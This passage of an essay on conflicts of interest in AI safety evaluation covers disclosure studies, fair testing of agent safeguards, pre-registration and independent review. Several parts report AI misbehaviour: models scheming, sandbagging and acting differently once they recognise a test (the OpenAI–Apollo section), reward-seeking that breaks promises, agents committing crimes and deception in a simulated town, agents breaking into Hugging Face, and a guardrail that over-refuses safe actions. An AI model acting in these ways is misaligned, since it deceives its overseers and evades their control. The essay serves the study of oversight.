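Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, but that is weak evidence of anything improper. The public version was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let the earlier model use more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed.

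Epoch promised to make industry funding and data access public, and to tell future contributors about both before they started work. It also began withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When it later produced a harder set of 50 problems, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld the solutions to 20. Withholding solutions probably helps readers more than the promise of disclosure, because Epoch can then compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. But few people outside the two organisations would have known to ask for such a check while the arrangement was secret.

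Epoch was not recommending a safeguard, so its conflict differed from that of a company selling runtime gates. But in both cases, if an evaluator agrees by contract to keep its funder's name secret, it gives up the ability to disclose that funder even before it has any results.

### Does disclosure work?

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), suggests that disclosure can make matters worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the second incentive.

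Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about the payment and about $24 when the estimator did. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than estimators who did not know, and their advisers earned more.

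Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and because they may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. A company that recommends its own gates could easily do the same. Once it has stated that it sells them, its staff might feel entitled to argue for them as strongly as they like.

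However, the experiment leaves out much of what restrains a real developer. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and the estimators could not check the jars themselves. A company that publishes its logs and expects to sell to the same customers for years has more to lose from exaggerating. The result seems most relevant to the parts of a report that nobody can check, such as predictions of how agents will behave in five years.

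Readers respond to disclosures in some settings. In a randomised study that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers varied the quality of each trial's methods and the funding information. Each summary mentioned a drug company with financial ties to the author, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funding source.

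The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial. The odds ratio was 0.68 compared with summaries that did not mention funding, and 0.52 compared with government-funded trials. An odds ratio of 0.52 means that if half the doctors would prescribe the drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would do so after a company-funded one. The doctors also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, though the methods were the same.

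The doctors recognized better trials and preferred the drugs tested in them, but they discounted company-funded trials at every level of quality. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor-in-chief, objected in an editorial called *Believe the Data*, arguing that readers should judge a trial by its design and conduct. But the review by Lundh and colleagues suggests that even a careful reader can miss the effect of sponsorship. Some discount therefore seems justified even for a trial that looks rigorous, though the doctors had no way of knowing how large it should be.

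Expert reviewers seem to respond less to disclosures. In 2019 Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues reported a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* involving 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. The journal randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' full ICMJE disclosures. Reviewers who saw them gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosures and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.26, which makes a meaningful drop unlikely.

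The reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and believed they could correct for them. They may have read the whole manuscript, found the methods sound and seen no reason to mark it down, or they may have overestimated their ability to correct for a bias they could not see. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knew which papers were biased. Either way, an editor who sends a disclosure to reviewers should not assume that they will adjust for the conflict.

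The doctors and the reviewers may have behaved differently because they had different tasks. The doctors had little more than a short summary, so the source of the money was one of their few clues. Most people who learn about an agent-control experiment do so through a headline or a blog post, which puts them in the doctors' position. That strengthens the case for putting the disclosure where they will see it.

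Disclosure can also help before anyone reads it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who expected to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, apparently because they did not want to seem biased. A developer can't avoid having a product, but it can often refuse a funder's veto, keep its sales staff out of the experiment's design or give the analysis to somebody without shares in the company. It has more reason to do so if it will have to disclose these arrangements.

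Disclosure also helps other people decide what to investigate. Once Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI was public, outsiders could ask who had seen the solutions and which problems Epoch had kept back. They could not have learned this by discounting the score by a fixed percentage. For an agent-control experiment, a statement that four of nine scenarios are missing should lead readers to ask for those four. They would learn more from them than from any general estimate of how biased companies are.

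Kesselheim and colleagues' results also point to a problem with leaving disclosure to authors. Doctors trusted trials that did not mention funding more than trials that named a company as the funder, so a sponsor could have gained by keeping quiet. Readers of agent research will give developers the same reason to keep quiet if they are skeptical only of companies that admit to an interest. When a report has no disclosure, it is safer to look up what the developer sells and be as skeptical as if the developer had disclosed its interest.

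## Testing the remedy fairly

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a developer would gain from selling its remedy, but someone has to test the remedy to find out whether it works. Often only the developer will pay for that test. The developer can still design it so that its own interest has few chances to affect the result. Most of the precautions are cheap, but many work only if they are in place before the first run.

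### State a claim that could turn out to be false

A developer should first rewrite its recommendation as a prediction about particular agents, tools and rules, because no experiment could contradict the statement that businesses need verified agents. For example, a seller of runtime gates might predict that its gate will cut the share of runs with an unauthorised payment from about 50% to 20% or less, while refusing no more than 2% of legitimate payments. The claim fails if the gate misses either target.

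The prediction should also be about an outcome the remedy doesn't guarantee by definition. Emergence AI writes that a gate makes the misuse of a tool "uncallable". That is true of any tool the gate correctly covers, so an experiment that counted only successful misuse of those tools would give the gate a perfect score. It is much less certain whether agents would still lie to each other, how much ordinary work the gate would prevent, and whether a simpler remedy would work as well.

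### Give the rivals a fair chance

A remedy that works better than no safeguard may still not be worth buying. The test should also include whatever a sensible customer would try first, such as clearer instructions, fewer tools or a different model. Each alternative should be developed by someone who wants it to succeed. If a developer spends six months on its own product and an afternoon on the alternative, its product will probably win, but the developer will learn little from the comparison.

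Yang compared AgentTrust, the program that inspects agents' actions before they run, with several alternatives on 300 test cases. One of them, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a framework for keeping chatbots within limits, wrongly flagged 96.2% of the safe actions. Yang had connected NeMo to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, using a custom prompt. When Yang queried the same model directly with a different prompt, it wrongly flagged only 7.5%. The setup may therefore explain much of NeMo's failure, although Yang attributes it to the framework's design rather than its tuning, arguing that NeMo was designed for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. An engineer who knew the framework well could have found out whether the setup was the cause.

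### Report each kind of mistake

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference that matters most to a customer. On the same 300 cases, AgentTrust's rules were right 95.0% of the time, flagging 2.3% of safe actions and letting through 5.4% of the actions they should have blocked. When Yang added a language model as a second opinion, the share of dangerous actions let through fell to 0.8%, but the share of safe actions flagged rose to 9.0% and overall accuracy fell to 88.0%. Accuracy alone would favor the rules without the model, but a bank might gladly accept more interruptions to let fewer dangerous actions through.

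Whether to add the second opinion depends on how common dangerous actions are. AgentTrust should block 43% of the actions in the test, a far higher share than most businesses would see. If only 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, then in 100,000 actions the rules alone would miss about 5 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 2,300 safe ones. Adding the second opinion would reduce the misses to about 1 but increase the safe actions flagged to about 9,000. If a developer publishes both error rates, customers can do this calculation themselves.

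Developers should also report delays and components that showed no benefit. The second opinion raised the typical time per action from about 2 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds. Yang also found that one component, which looks for harmless-looking actions that add up to an attack, made no difference to accuracy. The test cases present each action on its own, so the component had nothing to find. That explanation is fair, but customers still have no measured evidence that the component works.

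### Let other people write the test cases

Yang calls it "self-refereeing" when the same people build a safeguard and the benchmark that scores it. This can inflate a score without any cheating, since engineers tend to test for the dangers they had in mind when they wrote the rules. The score then mostly measures how well the engineers carried out their own ideas. Yang took three steps to counter this, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

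Yang removed four rules from the product and the headline score that recognised invented web addresses in the test cases, such as evil.com. This lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.0%. However, Yang had used the same 300 cases to develop the other rules. Yang also decided the correct answer for every case, following written guidelines that treat certain password files as dangerous, and the program's rules look for many of the same files. The 95.0% therefore largely measures how often the program agrees with Yang.

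The second measure was a set of 630 further cases, written after Yang had frozen an earlier version of the rules. But when one of these cases exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. The headline score of 96.7% comes from the patched rules, and the paper's comparison with rivals gives 95.4% for the same cases. Yang says this is not a test on unseen cases. The score before any patches would have better shown how the program handles dangers Yang did not foresee.

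Yang also published the cases, answers and code, and invited outsiders to dispute the answers or write their own cases. This makes an independent check possible, but nobody is obliged to do one. The project's instructions explain how a second person could label a sample, but the level of agreement they give is Yang's expectation, not a measurement.

The test is stronger if outsiders write the cases from a description of what the safeguard should do, without seeing its rules. They keep the cases secret until the developer hands over a final version, then run the test once. If the developer patches the safeguard afterwards, it can report both scores and ask for new cases. Choosing and paying these outsiders raises its own problems, but even a colleague from another department would be better than the engineer who wrote the rules.

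### Fix the plan before collecting the data

A developer with excellent test cases can still measure many things and report only the best result. Emergence World has eleven indicators of how a town is doing. Suppose a new gate affects none of them. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each indicator has a 2.5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the indicators are unrelated, there is about a 24% chance that at least one will.

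Pre-registration is meant to prevent the developer from choosing its methods to fit the results. Before the first run, the developer publishes a dated plan that names the main measure, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run and the analysis. It can still explore the data afterwards, as long as it labels those results exploratory.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

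Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, so nearly half might have reported success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25, so commercial support did not lead to many favourable results once researchers named the outcome in advance.

But the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute also became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow them to conclude that registration caused the change.

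Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the question and methods before the research begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

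This is not a clean comparison either. In *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) point out that researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, since publication is guaranteed, and that the format may attract unusually careful people. Chambers helped introduce the format and has an interest in its success, so it is to his credit that he raises these doubts.

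Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* found that positive results were no less common in pre-registered psychology studies than in similar studies that were not pre-registered, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones.

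The difference probably arises because a plan does little good if nobody compares it with the final paper, or if researchers can quietly abandon a disappointing study. Registered reports address both problems. An AI developer could copy them by asking an outsider to review its plan and announcing a date for publishing the results, whatever they are.

A heart trial takes years, but a developer can often run an agent experiment privately over a weekend and then register a plan that it already knows will succeed. The plan should therefore list every earlier run, and the main test should use scenarios that the developer has never tried.

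### Agree the test with a sceptic

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and write down in advance what each expects. They also agree on which results would count against each side's view. A neutral third person often settles disputes about the method.

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about how people judge probabilities, published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) cites later examples on loss aversion, ecology and two theories of consciousness. The main results of the consciousness study, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory. Adversarial collaboration therefore seems better at producing a test that both sides accept than at changing their minds. That may be enough for a customer who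 only wants to know the test's result.

A seller of formal verification could test agent safeguards together with an engineer who thinks ordinary permission checks are sufficient. The seller might predict that the verified gate will let through at most half as many forbidden actions as the ordinary check, while the engineer might predict a difference too small to justify the cost. Each would look for unfairness in the other's half of the test, so the rival remedy would have someone motivated to defend it.

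Both sides can still benefit if agents look dangerous. If one company sells gates and the other sells permission software, neither has much reason to object to an unrealistically harsh scenario. So at least one participant should be someone who doubts that solving the problem requires a product.

### The missing experiment for Emergence World

Emergence World compared different models under the same safeguards. The missing experiment would test one model under different safeguards, using four groups of runs, called arms.

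| Arm | What the agents work under |
|---|---|
| No added safeguard | The original prompts, written rules and location checks |
| Stronger written rules | Prompts that state every prohibition and no longer offer violence as a way to meet a need |
| Simple permission list | Ordinary code that refuses forbidden actions |
| Formally verified gate | Code that enforces the same policy, with a proof that it does so |

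The last two arms must enforce the same policy, or the experiment will compare two policies instead of two methods. The arms would tie on a rule as simple as a ban on arson, so the policy needs some rules that ordinary code could easily get wrong. For example, an agent might be allowed to take another's credits only to collect a fine that the town has approved, and only up to the amount of the fine. Two teams could build the arms from the same policy text in the same number of hours. If the arms still tied, the seller of proofs would have useful evidence that its method did no better than ordinary code on this policy.

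The choice of model matters too. Claude's agents committed no crimes, so no safeguard could have reduced their total, while Grok's agents were all dead within about four days. A useful test needs a model and a set of prompts with which roughly half of the unprotected runs go wrong, and the experimenters could use trial runs to find them. They should then assign runs to arms at random and mix the arms over time, in case the model's maker updates it during the experiment. Emergence AI says the live news and weather can be switched off, which would remove another source of variation.

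#### What to measure

The original crime measure counts only successful acts. A gate will turn nearly every forbidden act into a failed attempt, so the experimenters should report attempts and successes separately. If attempts stay high while successes fall, the agents are no better behaved and only the gate is stopping them.

Deception in messages is harder to count. Emergence AI checked its automated classifier's output and found that it had labelled some true statements about thefts and arson as fabricated. Such errors could badly distort this experiment, because an arm with more crime would contain more true accusations, and so more false reports of deception. A gate that reduced crime would then appear to make the agents more honest, even if it had not. People who do not know which arm a message came from should check the flagged messages against the town's records.

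The other two outcomes are the work completed and the legitimate actions blocked. A gate that refused every action would let no crimes succeed, but it would do terribly on both of these. The original indicators count votes and posts, which agents can produce in large numbers without doing anything useful, so the agents should also have tasks with a clear end point. To find wrongly blocked actions, reviewers can take a random sample of refusals and decide whether the policy allowed each refused action.

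#### Count runs, not agents

The ten agents in each run affect one another, so they can't be treated as ten separate results. One arsonist can leave several others homeless, and one theft can start a feud. In the mixed world, two agents committed most of the violations, and a different start might have produced a much calmer town.

The experimenters apply the safeguard, a gate, to a whole town of agents, so each town counts as one result. Suppose all ten agents die in one run without the gate and all ten survive in one run with it. If the agents were independent, a standard test would put the probability of such a lopsided split arising by chance at about 1 in 92,000. But if half of all runs kill everyone, with or without the gate, one run of each kind would produce this result a quarter of the time.

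#### How many runs

Say that a run ends in collapse if fewer than half of its agents are alive at the end. Suppose that half of the unprotected runs collapse, and that the experimenters want to detect a fall to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The standard formula for the number of runs in each arm is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

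Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The numerator is about 3.46 and the denominator is 0.09, so n is about 38.5. This rounds up to 39 runs per arm, or 156 in total.

That number is enough for one comparison, such as the verified gate against no safeguard. Comparing all three safeguards with the unprotected arm creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the requirement to 52 runs per arm.

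The comparison a customer most needs, between the permission list and the verified gate, requires even more runs. If the list reduces collapses to 20% and the gate reduces them to 10%, detecting the difference reliably would take 199 runs per arm. With 39 runs per arm, the experiment would probably miss it, and the seller of the cheaper product could then claim the two were equally good. The plan should therefore specify how large a difference would matter, and the report should give the range of differences consistent with the data.

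With 20 towns running at once, 156 runs of 15 days each would take about four months. The original worlds had visibly diverged within a week, so seven-day runs could halve that time. But they would miss problems that develop more slowly, and finding those is the main reason for having such a platform. It may be better to run most of the towns for a week and a few for much longer.

After the test, the developer should release the logs of every run, including trial runs and runs that crashed, along with the prompts, the permission list, and the gate's specification and proof. Outsiders could then repeat a smaller version of the test with their own scenarios. Outsiders should do this soon, because Emergence AI warns that exact repetition depends on the models remaining available.

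### OpenAI's training against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI published a study, conducted with an outside partner, Apollo Research, of its own remedy, training meant to stop models from scheming. The training taught models to consult written rules against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, many of them very different from the training.

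The researchers also reported serious doubts about these numbers. The models often recognised that they were being tested, and the training made them say so more openly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this recognition from a model's written reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests. In another experiment, further training aimed only at performance removed part of the benefit.

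OpenAI would benefit if its training worked, while Apollo, whose main research subject is scheming, had less reason to declare the problem solved. That difference may have helped keep the caveats in the paper alongside the good news. But a joint paper is not an outside review, because its authors have to agree on the text. Apollo also had a continuing relationship with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists seven model assessments published before the study appeared, six of them for OpenAI. Apollo can refuse to endorse a result, as it did in February 2026 when it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but that is harder to do in a paper written with the developer.

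Later work has strengthened the doubt about tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what their developers want or what they believe a grader, the process that scores their answers, will reward. They trained copies of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task in one version and honesty in the other. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

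With a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had apparently become more sensitive to what it thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues also cite the 2025 study as preliminary evidence that training against misbehaviour carries over less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders.

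These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment did not retest the 2025 remedy. It gives a reason why a model might pass the earlier tests without having changed as intended. OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote both papers. The result is awkward for OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but it suits Apollo. The problem also affects other developers. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously assessed.

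More tests of the same kind would not settle whether the training works. A better experiment would compare trained and untrained versions of the same model on ordinary work that gives little sign of being a test. People outside both organisations would count the covert actions.

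## Arranging independent review

Even a developer that tests its remedy fairly still counts its own results and writes its own report. In an independent review, the work is examined by people who gain nothing from a particular result, and the developer cannot silence or replace them because of what they find. Many reviews that companies call independent don't meet this standard. For example, a company can hire an excellent university team but keep the right to approve its report. The terms of a review therefore matter at least as much as the reviewers' reputation, and the developer and reviewers should agree on them before anyone has seen a result.

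### What to review

The cheapest option is to review only the finding. An outsider with the complete logs of Emergence World could recount the crimes in the mixed world and check whether the total is 352 or 237, probably within a few days. But buyers mostly want to know whether the remedy works, which they can't learn from a recount. If the company then advertises an "independently reviewed" study, many readers will assume the reviewer also endorsed the recommendation.

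Reviewing the remedy costs more because the reviewer may have to run a new experiment. A company that recommends its own product and can afford only one review should usually have the remedy reviewed, since the company's interest is most likely to bias that claim. If nobody has tested the remedy, a reviewer can find this out in an hour and require the company to state it.

A reviewer can also examine the methods without repeating the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and changed the procedure in response.

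The reviewer also needs a claim specific enough to check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its principles for third-party assessments, defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and asks developers to state the claim's conditions, assumptions and limits. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the reviewer's conclusion to the version, uses and operating conditions examined. Under that rule, a company could not cite a review of its gate at an airline desk when selling the gate to a bank.

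### Who selects the reviewer and who pays

Developers that want a review usually choose the reviewer and often pay them. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants.

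The researchers left 240 plants under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. At the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their chimney gases. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by chance.

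Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more accurately at the plants that had not chosen them. So the old system's main problem was probably the auditors' incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

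The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The effect may also be smaller in AI research, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that exceeded the limits, which gave plants a strong reason to want false readings. A second technician can also remeasure the particulates in a chimney, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an agent's message was deceptive. But reviewers of AI experiments have the same basic incentive as the auditors, because they may not be hired again if they embarrass a client.

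AI developers could easily copy the repeat checks. Suppose a reviewer has misreported 10% of a large set of runs, and a second person recounts 20 of them at random. If the second person notices every error in those 20, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who expects this check has a good reason to be careful.

A central fund is harder to set up because it needs many companies to take part. Kalkar and colleagues proposed one in November 2026. Companies would pay for the reviews, but a separate body would select qualified reviewers and distribute the money. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could benefit from more evaluation, but the Gujarat experiment supports their idea whether or not readers trust them.

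Until a fund like this exists, a single developer can imitate it. The developer could propose five qualified reviewers and ask a university or journal to pick one at random. It could also pay the university the whole fee in advance, so that the developer can't withhold the money after an unfavorable review. The university should be free to add names, because otherwise the developer could fill the list with friends.

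#### Paid and unpaid reviewers

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept money from the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research generally asks for payment at fair market value, because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and wants evaluation to become an established industry. METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

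An evaluator that refuses payment from developers usually depends on donors instead, and donors have their own views about AI. It may also want an invitation to test the developer's next model, which matters more to it than a fee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the main standard for outside evaluators, cannot address this pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025.

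American accounting firms accept money from the companies they audit, but they must disclose their other ties to them. Under Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these firms, a firm must take several steps before it accepts a new audit client. It must describe in writing every relationship with the company or its senior financial staff that people could reasonably think affects its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects with the company's audit committee, a group of directors, and keep a record of the discussion. The firm must repeat these steps every year and confirm in writing that it is independent.

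A listed company's audit committee hires its auditor, which gives managers less power to replace an auditor they dislike. Start-ups seldom have such a committee, so a start-up's reviewer should publish the review letter instead.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum issued stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that the companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on what they find. These conditions would prevent the most obvious abuses, but a company could meet them and still choose and pay its evaluator, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

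### What access the reviewer gets

Outsiders can learn a good deal from published documents alone. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

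The reviewers first read the argument separately and listed their concerns. They then worked out ways a model used inside Google could cause harm, looked for counterexamples and built rival arguments. Two of them each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described the system it was assessing. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the argument to decide about releasing the model. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. It labelled its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They pointed out that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed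 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone trying to hide anything.

This was useful work, but reviewers can't tell from a published paper whether a company forgot to switch on one of its monitors. To find problems like that, a reviewer usually has to be an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a model developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

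Two early examples of independent review took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that Anthropic uses on its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

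In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

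Critics told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

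Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

| Review | People and time | Main limits on access |
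|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Six people, a day a week for three months | Published documents and little contact with the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Only some of the internal monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site | No queries to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed topics, with restrictions on talking to staff |
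| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |

Limited access weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. Apollo needs only one clear case to show that a model tried to subvert its developer, but it would need to see a large share of the models' internal work to reasonably say that none had. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that Nightingale researchers thought the restrictions could prevent a definitive finding. If Apollo's report finds nothing wrong, readers should check how much it was able to examine.

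Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer that refuses a request should have a specific reason and share it with the evaluator.

Reviewers of a simulation like Emergence World need the prompts, the code and the logs of every run, including the unpublished ones, and enough computing credit to repeat a few of the runs. They should also be able to talk privately to the engineers, who know which early versions the team abandoned and why.

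### Who controls publication

A developer that can block an unfavorable report has an advantage even if it never uses that power, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors, which required them to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publication. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that year that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and said this was not true of the other reports on its website. OpenAI said it reviewed such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval requirement also allowed it to block them.

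The 2026 agreements are better. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so a group above the company's managers can read the parts withheld from the public.

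In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and how the redactions affect its conclusions.

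The terms on conversations with employees are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week and no record of this survives. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would not learn what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but Apollo could do that just as well by publishing such statements as unconfirmed.

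Some delay before publication is reasonable if a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, and OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems first. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or the developer can block publication by extending it indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and would have the evaluator state whether each redaction matters to the conclusions.

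A small company that has simulated a town with other companies' models has few secrets, so ten working days to correct factual errors should be enough. The reviewer should be free to publish even if the company does not release its own study. Otherwise, the company could commission several reviews and publish only the most favorable one.

### Whether the reviewer may sell a remedy

Companies that sell safeguards can be very good reviewers, since their engineers routinely look for ways agents fail. But they gain from finding faults in a competitor's safeguard and have a reason to be lenient when reviewing a potential customer. American law limits a similar problem by forbidding accounting firms from selling certain services, such as designing financial information systems, to the listed companies they audit.

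Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's programme, may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call its work independent review. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer could still make it reluctant to annoy OpenAI.

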